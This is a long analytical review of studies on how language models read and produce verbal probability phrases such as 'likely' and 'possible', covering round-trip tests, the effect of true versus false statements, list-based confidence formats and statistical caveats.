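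More variation doesn't always indicate failure, though. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and several other large models gave almost the same number each time for nearly every phrase, but their numbers for "possible" varied much more when they explained their answers. Petridis and colleagues suggest that explaining brings out different meanings of the word, while a number alone reflects only the model's default reading. They didn't test whether the answers form two groups, as people's do, and ten answers per model would be too few to tell.

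The study used one wording for each prompt, so part of the upward shift may depend on that wording. It also left each model at its default temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Companies choose different defaults, which could partly explain why some models varied more than others.

### Earlier models and phrases in sentences

Language models could not always do this. In 2022, Sileo and Moens tested GPT-2 and RoBERTa, both tiny by current standards at fewer than 130 million parameters, without asking them for numbers. They used pairs of sentences for which people had rated how probable the second was, given the first. They wrote two versions of the second sentence, one with the phrase whose survey median was closest to the rating and one with a phrase at least 40 points away. For example, after "A man in a white shirt taking a picture", the correct version is "It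 is certain that a man takes a picture", and a wrong one is "It is unlikely that a man takes a picture".

A model passed an example if it gave the correct version the higher score. GPT-2 did so 46 percent of the time and RoBERTa 53 percent, while guessing would get 50 percent. Two researchers who tried 100 examples averaged 89.5 percent. RoBERTa reached 84 percent after Sileo and Moens trained it on examples of the task, so even a small model could learn to match phrases to probabilities. Misreading the phrases may not fully explain why the models did poorly without training on the task, because they also had to judge how probable the second sentence was.

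They also tested whether models could combine phrases. For example, if one event is likely and another is impossible, it doesn't follow that both are likely to happen. On the simpler version of this task, GPT-2 scored 50 percent and RoBERTa scored 63 percent. Training on examples raised RoBERTa's score to 98 percent.

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, asked larger models for numbers. They used the 17 phrases from the Fagen-Ulmschneider survey and compared the models with its 123 respondents. They placed each phrase in 15 short sentences, such as "They will probably launch before us", and in 11 longer ones. Ten more sentences described someone's habits, each in a "he" version and a "she" version. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two small Llama models, and ERNIE 4.0 from the Chinese company Baidu, which was trained mainly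 on Chinese text and prompted only in Chinese.

In the short sentences, GPT-3.5's readings differed from people's for 11 of the 17 phrases and GPT-4's for 12. Tang and colleagues tested for differences with the Mann–Whitney U test, ranking both groups' answers together to check whether one group's tended to rank higher. GPT-4's median differed from people's by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points for "probable", "unlikely", "we doubt" and "little chance". It matched people's median for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". GPT-3.5 was closer to people than GPT-4 in most comparisons, although GPT-4 was the more capable model. The Llama models were often further away.

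The counts of 11 and 12 include both small and large differences. GPT-3.5's median for "probable" was only five points from people's. That gap passed the test for a difference, but the median is still between 60 and 75, the range that covers the middle half of the survey's answers. GPT-4's 15-point difference for "likely" is more serious because it puts GPT-4 outside the middle half, whether it was higher or lower than people.

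Kejriwal (2026) summarised the work for general readers in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, after *npj Complexity* had published it. According to the headline, chatbots mean 80 percent by "likely" and people take it to mean 65 percent. In the article, Kejriwal offers those figures only as an example of what might happen. People's median for "likely" in the survey was 70 percent.

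He also writes that the models' estimates often became more rigid when "he" changed to "she". The 2024 version of the study gives little support for this. Within each model, changing the pronoun made no significant difference for nearly all phrases. The closest to an exception was "probably" in GPT-4, where the medians were equal and the p-value was 0.07. The answers varied notably little for both pronouns, and "highly likely", "improbable" and a few other phrases each got only a single number.

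GPT-3.5 read some negative phrases differently in the "he" sentences than in the neutral ones, by four points for "almost no chance" and five for "little chance". The difference may come from the topics rather than gender, since the neutral sentences are about subjects such as concerts, a film festival and an airfield, while the others are about taking the bus to work or reading before bed. Isolating the effect of gender would require sentences that differ only in the pronoun.

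The language of the prompt made a larger difference for some phrases. When Tang and colleagues switched from English to Chinese, the number for "highly likely" changed by 10 points in both GPT models, and the number for "very good chance" changed by 15 points in GPT-3.5 and 10 in GPT-4. For "we doubt", the change was 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4, and ERNIE's median differed from people's by 40 points. Translation probably explains much of this, since *huaiyi*, a common Chinese verb for "doubt", can also mean to suspect that something is true.

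It is also unclear which Chinese readings are wrong. The human answers came from an English survey, mostly of undergraduates, with no comparable group of Chinese speakers, so ERNIE could differ from American students and still agree with Chinese readers. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* raises the same objection, that phrases such as "probable" may have different meanings in the two languages.

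### Why the two verdicts differ

Petridis and colleagues conclude that models follow human readings closely, while Tang and colleagues conclude that models diverge from people on most phrases. The studies tested no models in common, and most of the models in Petridis and colleagues' 2026 study are years newer than Tang and colleagues' newest OpenAI model, a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Progress in models could explain some of the difference, but GPT-3.5 matched people better than GPT-4 did, so newer models may not always read phrases more like people.

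The prompts also differed. In the 2026 study, the prompt gave only a phrase and a scale with three defined points. Tang and colleagues gave the model a whole sentence and asked, "with what probability do you think they will launch before us?" A model can answer that question with its own estimate of how likely the event is. The longer sentences included one about whether the moon landing was a hoax and one about whether global temperatures will decrease significantly. A model that answers 2 percent to "it was probably a hoax" may be interpreting "probably" correctly but rating the claim itself as unlikely.

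The human benchmarks differ too. Petridis and colleagues compared average model answers with average human answers from 20 studies, while Tang and colleagues compared model answers with individual answers from one survey. That survey did not include "possible", the word with the largest gap in the 2026 study, so the 2024 study has no result for it.

Finally, the two groups had different standards for agreement. The group with the favourable verdict looked at the order of the phrases and the general closeness of two curves, while the other counted phrases with a statistically significant difference, however small. By that second standard, the newer models would not look perfect either, since their upward shift is also statistically significant. Tang and colleagues' results for ERNIE also depend on the measure. The model's readings differed significantly from people's for 12 phrases, but the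 Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one whole distribution of answers differs from another, was low for every phrase except "we doubt".

The differences matter most to an evaluator measuring calibration. Using GPT-4's value for "likely" instead of the survey's would have shifted the measured overconfidence or underconfidence of "likely" answers by 15 points.

### When someone else uses the phrase

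In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues separated the speaker's opinion from the reader's. They used sentences of the form "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked for the probability from Maria's point of view. The reader knows nothing about Maria or her boss, so only the phrase indicates how sure she is. The task requires theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what another person believes.

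Belem and colleagues wrote 60 such unverifiable statements and combined them with 14 phrases, from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain". Participants in the United States answered in steps of five from 0 to 100, and each saw every phrase twice. The researchers removed five people whose answers were almost unrelated to the general order of the phrases, which left 94. Between April and June 2024, they gave ten models nearly the same questions, with two worked examples in each prompt.

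Their main measure is proportional agreement, which is the share of people in this baseline survey who gave the same number for the same phrase:

proportional agreement of an answer = share of baseline answers for that phrase that equal it

Suppose 50 percent of people read a phrase as 70, 30 percent as 75 and 20 percent as 60. An answer of 70 scores 50, 75 scores 30 and 60 scores 20. Any other answer, even 65, scores zero. The researchers average these scores over all of a reader's answers and all 14 phrases.

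The best possible score is well below 100 because people disagree. A reader who always gave the most common answer would score 27.6, and one who picked at random from the 21 options would score about 4.8. The table gives results for unverifiable statements and for the verifiable ones described below. The error is the distance, in points, between a reader's average for a phrase and the average in the baseline survey, so lower is better.

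| Reader | Agreement, unverifiable | Agreement, verifiable | Error, unverifiable | Error, verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 17.6 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| Gemini Pro | 25.4 | 21.3 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 24.4 | 22.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.6 | 18.9 | 5.6 | 13.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 21.8 | 15.2 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.8 | 18.6 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.7 | 15.3 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
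| GPT-4o | 18.9 | 15.2 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.8 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| OLMo 7B | 11.1 | 7.6 | 21.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 8.1 | 5.3 | 20.2 | 25.1 |

On unverifiable statements, seven of the ten models matched the typical human reading significantly better than individual people did. Only the smallest models did badly. OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B did not even consistently give higher numbers to phrases that express more certainty.

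Beating individual people on this measure is easier than it sounds, because the measure rewards always giving the typical answer. In the example with three answers, a model that always answers 70 scores 50. A person chosen at random has a 50% chance of scoring 50, a 30% chance of scoring 30 and a 20% chance of scoring 20, which averages 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 38. People score lower because their answers vary, not because they misunderstand the phrase. Most of the models' answers varied much less, partly because Belem and colleagues always took each model's most probable answer. A model is therefore a good source for a phrase's typical value but a poor guide to how much people disagree about it.

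### True and false statements

Models did less well when they were already inclined to treat the statement as true or false. Belem and colleagues opened with an example from June 2024, in which they asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two almost identical passages about something scientists believed was "probable". The headline began "Scientists Conclude" when the claim was that human activity is the main driver of climate change, but described a study that "Suggests Possible Link" when the claim was that early vaccination increases the chances of autism. A careful editor might also have weakened the second headline, so the example doesn't prove that ChatGPT misread the word. But readers of the two headlines would not know that the scientists had expressed the same degree of certainty.

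To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 60 verifiable statements about well-known facts, half true and half false. One true statement was that New York is known as the Big Apple, and its false counterpart was that New York is known as the Big Orange. The question was the same as before, so if a speaker believes it is "likely" that New York is known as the Big Orange, the right answer still depends on what "likely" means to the speaker.

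The distinction between true and false statements is only useful here if the models can classify them correctly. Belem and colleagues tested this in four models by asking whether each statement was true, false or unknown. GPT-4 Turbo labelled all the unverifiable statements unknown, all the true ones true and 93 percent of the false ones false. GPT-4o did about as well, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini Pro were right in at least 83 percent of cases in every category.

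Agreement with the baseline fell for all ten models, by 4.3 points on average, compared with 0.9 points for a new group of 89 people. Only four models still scored higher than individual people. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B, which had been ahead on unverifiable statements, were now slightly behind.

GPT-4 Turbo's average error fell even though its agreement also fell. This can happen because the error is calculated from the average reading over true and false statements together. If a model reads a phrase ten points too high when the statement is true and ten points too low when it is false, the mistakes cancel out and the error is zero. An evaluator who looks only at average readings could miss these mistakes.

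On average, the six models with the highest agreement read a phrase as 7.0 points lower when the statement was false than when it was true. People showed a much smaller difference. The models' gap was about 5.7 points for "uncertain" and 49.5 points for "possible", which is larger than the distance between "unlikely" and "likely" in UM-Lookup.

If all 14 phrases count equally, "possible" accounts for about half of the 7.0-point average gap. The other 13 phrases would then have an average gap of about 3.7 points. For most phrases, the models' numbers depended mainly on the phrase itself, with a modest influence from the models' own knowledge.

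A simple formula, which is not from the study, gives a sense of the size of that influence. Suppose a model's reading is a mixture of the phrase's usual value and its own belief in the statement:

reading = (1 − w) × usual value + w × own belief

Let w be the weight the model's own belief has in its answer. If that belief is 100 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, the answers for the two statements differ by 100 × w, so a gap of 7.0 points corresponds to a weight of 0.07. For "possible", the weight is almost 0.5, so the answer depends about as much on what the model believes as on what the speaker said.

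"Possible" is probably the phrase most affected by whether a statement is true because it rules out very little. A reader has to get the number from somewhere else. Some difference between true and false statements is reasonable. Most adults know that New York is called the Big Apple, so a speaker who calls this "possible" may well be surer than the word suggests. But people can make the same inference, and their answers changed far less, so a gap as large as the models' is hard to defend.

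With 400 statements from school science questions, every model except Gemma 2B, nine of the ten, again gave significantly lower readings for false statements. The differences ranged from 5.9 points for OLMo 7B to 17.3 for Llama 3 70B. This gap remained when Belem and colleagues took into account the probabilities the models assigned to different numbers, not only the most probable number. It was then 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 Turbo and 27.9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

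All of these models are from 2024 or earlier. Petridis and colleagues report good results for newer models in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, but they used phrases without a speaker or a statement, so their results don't show that the gap has closed. Testing that would require giving the newer models the same phrases with statements they rate as true and statements they rate as false.

### Using a model to score another model's phrases

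Whether a statement is true can affect the number a model assigns to its certainty phrase, which is a particular problem when one model scores another's stated certainty. The answers in such an evaluation are nearly always verifiable, and the scoring model may know which ones are right. Suppose a model gives two answers, "It's possible that the Suez Canal opened in 1869" and "It's possible that the Panama Canal opened in 1904." The Suez date is right, but the Panama Canal opened in 1914. A fixed table of phrases and numbers gives both answers the same value, while a scoring model that knows the dates might read the first "possible" as 70 and the second as 30.

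A scoring model that reads the same phrase as a higher number in right answers would make the tested model look better than it is. If the tested model used "possible" in every answer, its wording would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and a fixed table of phrases and numbers would correctly produce an AUROC of 0.5. A scoring model that always read "possible" higher in right answers would produce an AUROC of 1, but that score would come entirely from the scoring model's own knowledge. If the scoring model was mistaken about the facts, it would give right answers lower scores instead.

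An evaluator can reduce this risk by showing the scoring model only the wording around the claim, such as "It's possible that [statement]". The model's reading then can't depend on whether the claim seems true, much as in the sentences about Maria's boss. But hiding the claim also removes context that can legitimately change what a phrase means, such as how common or serious the event is. Where that context matters, the evaluator can keep the claim and separately test whether the scoring model reads the same phrase differently in true and false statements.

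## From a number to a phrase and back

A model can assign a sensible number to every certainty phrase and still use the phrases inconsistently. Suppose it assigns 70 percent to "likely", as many people do, but writes "likely" for any probability from 55 to 95 percent. It will then convert 90 percent to "likely", and "likely" back to 70 percent. Neither step looks unreasonable on its own, but together they lower the probability by 20 percentage points.

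Choosing a phrase also involves more than knowing what it means. Van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke (2022), in *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability*, describe theories in which each phrase has a sharp threshold on the probability scale. If "possible" covers everything above some low threshold, it is true of a 90 percent chance, but a speaker who wants to be informative would choose a stronger phrase. In experiments, people use a phrase most often near a central value and gradually less often farther from it. Van Tiel and colleagues found that sharp thresholds can explain this pattern if speakers have a communicative goal and limited cognitive abilities. On that account, a speaker's choice depends partly on the other phrases available, and a reader who sees only one phrase may not consider the alternatives.

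### The round-trip test

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* reports a test of whether the two directions agree. The model receives a whole number from 0 to 100 and gives a word or short phrase for that probability. In a separate query that doesn't mention the original number, it says what probability the phrase represents. The round-trip error is the absolute difference:

round-trip error = |original number − recovered number|

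Petridis and colleagues had the 19 models whose one-way readings they had measured convert numbers into phrases and back. If a model turns 80 into "very likely" and then reads "very likely" as 88, the error is 8 points. They drew 30 numbers at random, 26 of them distinct, and ran the conversion five times for each draw, which gave 150 trials per model.

The test measures whether a model attaches similar numbers to a phrase when writing it and when reading it. A model that wrote "unlikely" for 80 and read "unlikely" as 80 would have an error of zero, although it would mislead human readers. Because the error is an absolute difference, it doesn't show whether "unlikely" stands for a higher probability when the model writes it or when the model reads it.

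### What counts as a low error

A model that ignores the number and always answers 50 has an average error of 25, because the distance from 50 to a random point on the scale is spread evenly between 0 and 50. This is a better reference point than 33.3, the average distance between two unrelated random numbers, because a model can beat 33.3 without using the input.

Even a perfectly consistent model has some error if it has few phrases. Suppose it only ever gives back k different numbers. It does best by dividing the scale into k equal bands and answering with the midpoint of the band that contains the original number. Each band is 100 ÷ k wide, so the furthest a number can be from its midpoint is 50 ÷ k, and the average distance is half of that:

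lowest possible average error = 25 ÷ k

With k = 10, the bands are ten points wide and their midpoints are 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. Any number between 40 and 50 comes back as 45, which is at most 5 points off and 2.5 on average. The same is true of the other bands, so the lowest average error is 2.5. With k = 1, the formula gives 25, the average error of a model that always answers 50.

The derivation assumes that the original numbers are spread evenly over the scale, that the model's k values are the midpoints of equal bands, and that the model always picks the nearest value. Real vocabularies are less evenly spaced. A perfectly consistent model with the seven values 1, 5, 10, 50, 90, 95 and 99 would have an average error of 8.2, compared with a floor of 3.6, because it has no values between 10 and 50 or between 50 and 90. Petridis and colleagues attribute any excess over the floor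 to inconsistency in their main text, but they acknowledge in the appendix that poorly placed values can also cause it.

The way k is counted is also a problem, because it includes every different number a model returns. If a model converts "likely" to 68, 70 and 75 on three occasions, that one phrase adds three values to k. Inconsistent conversion can therefore lower a model's floor.

For comparison, an analyst who always chose whichever of Kent's five phrases was nearest to the given probability, and always converted it back to Kent's value for that phrase, would have an average error of 5.2 points, just above the minimum of 5 points possible with five values.

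### Results

The table gives each model's floor and average error. The last column shows how often the model's choice of phrase changed; lower numbers mean a more stable choice.

| Model | Different numbers (k) | Floor | Average error | Phrase variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 | 0.277 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 1.47 | 4.63 | 0.285 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.78 | 5.02 | 0.196 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19 | 1.32 | 5.19 | 0.273 |
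| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.78 | 6.02 | 0.258 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 1.79 | 6.74 | 0.208 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 1.79 | 7.05 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 1.92 | 7.15 | 0.242 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 17 | 1.47 | 7.61 | 0.250 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23 | 1.09 | 8.27 | 0.427 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.67 | 8.98 | 0.277 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 2.08 | 12.81 | 0.246 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 | 0.285 |
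| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 | 0.588 |
| Qwen 14B | 8 | 3.12 | 26.31 | 0.350 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 | 0.300 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 | 0.354 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.08 | 27.71 | 0.438 |

Twelve models have an average error below 9 points. GPT-5.5 has the lowest, at 4.49, which is slightly better than a perfectly consistent analyst would do with Kent's five phrases. GPT-5.4 returned only nine different numbers but used them efficiently, coming closest to its own floor.

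Claude Haiku 4.5's error of 15 points is about three-quarters of the distance between "likely" and "very likely" in UM-Lookup. An evaluator who scored this model's phrases by asking it what they mean could easily mistake an error this large for overconfidence or underconfidence.

The four models at the bottom did worse than the 25 points expected from always answering 50, but that figure is an average over many possible draws. For a single draw of 30 numbers, the error from always answering 50 has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it could easily have been 27 on the numbers actually used. It is safer to say that these four models did no better than a constant answer.

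### The shuffle test

A model can take the number into account and still have a high error. To test whether each model did so, Petridis and colleagues randomly paired its original and recovered numbers 5,000 times. They counted how often a random pairing had an average error at least as low as the real one.

If the original numbers are 10, 50 and 90 and a model gives back 20, 50 and 80, the errors are 10, 0 and 10. Of the six ways to pair the two sets of numbers, the real pairing has the lowest total error, so a random shuffle would match it only one time in six. With 150 trials, a shuffle would almost never do as well as the real pairing if the model recovered its numbers this closely. If a model always answers 50, the total error is the same however the numbers are paired, so every shuffle does as well as the real pairing.

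For 17 of the 19 models, almost no random pairing did as well as the real one. This group includes GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen 14B, although both had errors above 25. Their answers depended on the input but were often far off, and a model whose answers vary widely has a larger error than one that always answers 50.

For Mistral 7B, about 10 percent of the random pairings did as well as the real one. That is above the usual 5 percent threshold, so its round trips are statistically indistinguishable from chance. For Llama 3 8B, the share was 0.9 percent, which would normally be clear evidence that the model used the input. But with 19 tests, one or more models could pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.26 percent. Llama 3 8B fails at that threshold but passes with the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which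 starts from the same threshold for the strongest result and relaxes it for weaker ones. Mistral 7B fails with either correction.

Llama 3 8B's result may be weaker than it looks because the 150 trials are not independent. If a model happens to choose a suitable phrase for 80 and repeats it five times, shuffling the trials one by one counts one coincidence as five pieces of evidence. Shuffling each group of five repeats as a unit would be a stricter test.

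Petridis and colleagues write in their discussion that a small subset of models, including proprietary ones, is indistinguishable from chance. Their results support this only for Mistral 7B, an open model.

### How often the phrase changed

The measure of stability is how many different phrases a model gave for a number, divided by how many times it was shown that number. With five repeats, a score of 0.2 means the model gave the same phrase every time, and 1 means it gave five different phrases. A few numbers had more than five repeats, so averages can fall slightly below 0.2.

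GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always repeated their phrase, while Gemma 4 8B averaged 0.588, or about three different phrases in five attempts. Switching from "likely" to "probable" raises this figure as much as switching from "likely" to "unlikely", although the first switch makes almost no difference to a reader. GPT-OSS-20B's choice of phrase was among the least stable, but its average error was only 8.27, so many of its alternatives were probably close in meaning.

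Choosing phrases consistently doesn't guarantee a low error either. GPT-4o mini repeated its phrases slightly more consistently than GPT-5.5 but had nearly three times the error. GPT-5.4 nano's consistency was also ordinary, and Petridis and colleagues conclude that its problem was in turning the phrase back into a number. That fits its confused readings of "impossible" when it explained its answers. But a model can choose the same unsuitable phrase every time, so finding the fault would require looking at the phrases themselves.

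### Differences within model families

In every family with more than one size, the smallest model had the highest error. The average error was 7.61 for Gemma 4 26B and 20.69 for the 8B version, and 7.05 for GPT-4o and 12.81 for its mini version. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano had errors of 5.02, 8.98 and 26.77. Among the Claude models, Haiku had by far the highest error, but Sonnet had a slightly lower error than Opus, the larger model.

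Comparing models from one family removes some differences in design and training, but not all. A company may train its small model on different data or tune it differently, and each family has only two or three sizes. The results therefore suggest that size helps, but they don't show how much of the difference it explains.

Size alone doesn't predict the error across families. Qwen 14B did worse than Gemma 4 8B, and GPT-OSS-20B did much better than Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer versions of the full-size GPT-5 model didn't improve steadily either. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had errors between 4.49 and 7.15, and GPT-5 did better than three of them.

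### From data to a phrase

The round-trip test gives the model a probability, but in 2024 Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 data from which it had to estimate the probability before choosing a phrase. One prompt listed the heights of 20 specimens and asked how likely it was that another specimen would be below 99. The choices were "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" and "almost certainly not". Twelve of the 20 heights, a share of 0.6, were below 99. The right answer was "maybe", which Tang and colleagues assigned to shares from 0.41 to 0.61.

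They wrote 360 such prompts by combining three topics (heights, test scores and sounds), lists of three or five phrases, a narrow and a wide set of numbers, and 30 ranges. They then scored GPT-4 in four ways:

- whether the phrase matched the share of numbers in the range
- whether opposite ranges, such as "below 99" and "above 99", got opposite phrases
- whether the phrases stayed in order as the range widened or narrowed over five steps
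- whether the phrase moved in the right direction, or stayed the same, when the data required it between one step and the next

GPT-4 beat random guessing on all four measures, but most of its scores were well below 100 percent. It was nearly perfect at keeping five phrases in order, but only because it often chose the same phrase all five times, which that measure allows. Its score dropped steeply when the phrase had to change with the data. A model that always answered "maybe" would get full marks for five-step order, and also for opposite phrases, because "maybe" counts as its own opposite. Good scores on those two measures therefore mean little unless the model's phrases also match the data.

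GPT-4 matched the data more often with three phrases than with five, but a guess is also more likely to be right with three. The cut-offs matter too, since an answer of "likely" for the share of 0.6 would have counted as wrong even though "likely" began just above 0.61. Telling GPT-4 to compute the probability before choosing a phrase modestly improved its match with the data, and no other measure improved significantly.

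*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models, from small open models to GPT-5.4, on a similar task. Each prompt listed 100 probability estimates for an event such as a flood, a cancer diagnosis or a sighting of the northern lights. The estimates clustered around a peak somewhere between 5 and 95 percent. The model chose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The researchers ran each prompt ten times.

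One score measured how often the model repeated its phrase, and another measured how well its phrases followed the order of the peaks. GPT-5.4 scored 1.00 for repetition and 0.96 for order. Mistral 7B scored 0.92 and 0.51, and a 7B version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.96 and 0.18. A model can therefore repeat its phrases reliably even when they follow the numbers poorly.

The order score also penalises models that use few phrases. A model that used only three of the seven, in perfect order, would score 0.56, so Mistral 7B's 0.51 may partly reflect a narrow vocabulary. Comparing the phrases with published expert values avoids this problem. GPT-5.4's phrases were off by 8 points on average, while seven other models were off by 24 to 41. Always choosing "about as likely as not" would have been off by about 25, so those seven models did about as badly as that or worse.

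Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also tried stating the peak in the prompt, so the models no longer had to work it out from 100 numbers. No model improved, and several of the smaller ones got slightly worse. This suggests that choosing the phrase is the main difficulty, which fits the modest benefit GPT-4 got from computing the probability first.

The models also had to say how uncertain each set of estimates was, on a scale from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". Even GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 for order, and all nine models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". But the estimates varied little, with a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points, so a careful person might also have avoided "highly uncertain" and scored lower as a result.

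## Choosing certainty from a list instead of stating it freely

When a model states its certainty freely, it may write "probably", "I'm fairly sure" or "87 percent". When it chooses from a list, it can express only the degrees of certainty that the evaluator included. The list may therefore cause its stated certainty to differ between the two formats, even if the model is equally sure of its answer in both.

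In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) used a list of six certainty phrases: "very certain", "fairly certain", "moderately certain", "somewhat certain", "not certain" and "very uncertain". The list has no phrase for an even chance, so a model that would write "about fifty-fifty" in a free answer has to choose a phrase such as "somewhat certain" or "not certain".

The order of the list also ranks the words for the model. In ordinary speech it's unclear whether "moderately certain" is stronger than "somewhat certain", but the list puts one above the other. Six options in a row also suggest equal steps, and Kumar and colleagues scored them in steps of 0.2, from 1.0 at the top to 0 at the bottom. "Not certain" therefore gets 0.2, half its value in UM-Lookup.

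A list also lets the model compare the options. In a free sentence, the model may write "fairly certain" just because the phrase is common. Choosing it from a list that includes "very certain" implies that the stronger phrase didn't fit. Van Tiel and colleagues describe a similar effect in people, whose choice of phrase depends partly on the alternatives.

### Listed phrases and token probability

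Kumar and colleagues tested whether a model picks phrases that express more certainty when the token probability of its answer is higher. They first gave the model a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability of the letter it chose. If a letter could appear in two forms, such as "B" and "b", they used the more probable one. They then divided the chosen letter's probability by the total probability of all the listed letters. For example, if A has a probability of 0.54, B 0.27 and C 0.09, and the remaining 0.10 belongs to other text, the value for A is 0.54 ÷ 0.90 = 0.60.

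A second prompt repeated the question, the options and the answer, and told the model to analyse the answer in light of the other options and pick one of the six certainty phrases. The prompt attributed the answer to "a language model" because earlier work had found that models favour their own output. Kumar and colleagues chose words over a scale from 1 to 10 because they expected models to interpret words more consistently.

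The table gives the Spearman correlation between the phrase and the token probability on five sets of questions. All six models predate 2025.

| Questions | GPT-4 | GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.01 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| QASC | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
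| RiddleSense | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ARC | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

GPT-4's certainty phrases correlated moderately with its token probabilities, but the oldest GPT-3 model and the two small open models showed hardly any correlation. Kumar and colleagues describe every correlation as significant at the 1 percent level, but the smallest ones can't be, because a correlation that rounds to 0.00 would need more than 250,000 questions to reach that level.

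A model's certainty phrases can be right even when they correlate poorly with its token probabilities. Asked "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", GPT-4 chose "School" with a token probability of 0.99 but rated its certainty at only 0.2. Kumar and colleagues class this as internal overconfidence. Another explanation is that "School" is clearly the best of the listed options, but nobody can be certain where an unidentified person met a friend. The token probability reflects how strongly the model prefers "School" to the other options, while the phrase may reflect how certain it is that the answer is true.

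This method became common. Researchers ask a model a question, offer it a few certainty phrases, assign the phrases evenly spaced values and compare the result with another measure. But a study with only one list can't show how the list affected the results, because that requires asking for certainty about the same questions in more than one way.

### Three formats for the same questions

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three formats in five of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models. Four were trained to follow instructions and had 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The fifth was a 7-billion-parameter base model without that training. Each model got 500 questions from each of six sets, three of short factual questions and three of mathematics problems, for a total of 15,000 model-question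 pairs.

The formats were:

- a whole number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the answer is correct
- one of five labels: "certain", "fairly confident", "somewhat unsure", "mostly guessing" or "no idea"
- a decision to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

If a model has a stable degree of certainty about each question, its certainty should rank the questions similarly in all three formats. Before running the experiment, Ghosh and colleagues pre-registered a minimum Spearman correlation of 0.60 for every pair of formats, but no pair came close.

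| Formats compared | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

Assigning the labels different values would not change these correlations as long as the labels stay in the same order, so the choice of table cannot explain why the correlations are low.

### When answering pays

The answer-or-pass format needs no certainty phrases or numbers, but the scoring rule implies a probability. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is:

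expected score = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

Passing always scores 0 and answering scores 3p − 2 on average, so answering is better when p is above two-thirds. At 90 percent, the average score for answering is 0.7 points. To maximize its expected score, a model that states 90 or more should therefore always answer.

The Qwen models stated a certainty of 90 or higher in 13,121 of the 15,000 cases, but passed on the same question in 26.8 percent of those, about 3,500. Caution alone does not explain this well. At 90 percent certainty, a cautious model would pass only if it weighted each lost point at least 4.5 times as heavily as a gained one, since 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 2) = 4.5.

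The conflict doesn't show which response was wrong. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated certainty with other signals on 842 questions, and the models answered 28 percent of them correctly. At that rate, answering would lose about 1.2 points per question, so passing would usually be better and the stated 90 percent would be the mistake. Those questions cover only ten of the 30 combinations of model and question set, so the share of correct answers for all 15,000 could differ.

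Another possibility is that the models never applied the scoring rule. A small model may generally tend to pass when a prompt mentions a penalty, without comparing the penalty with its chance of being right. Changing the penalty would test this. If a wrong answer loses L points, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right, p, is above L ÷ (1 + L). The threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 and 90 percent for a penalty of 9. A model that uses the rule should pass more often as the penalty rises, and the extra passes should come from questions where its stated probability falls between the old and new thresholds.

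### How much the high numbers explain

A correlation needs variation, and 87 percent of the numbers were 90 or higher. This alone could prevent two formats from reaching 0.60.

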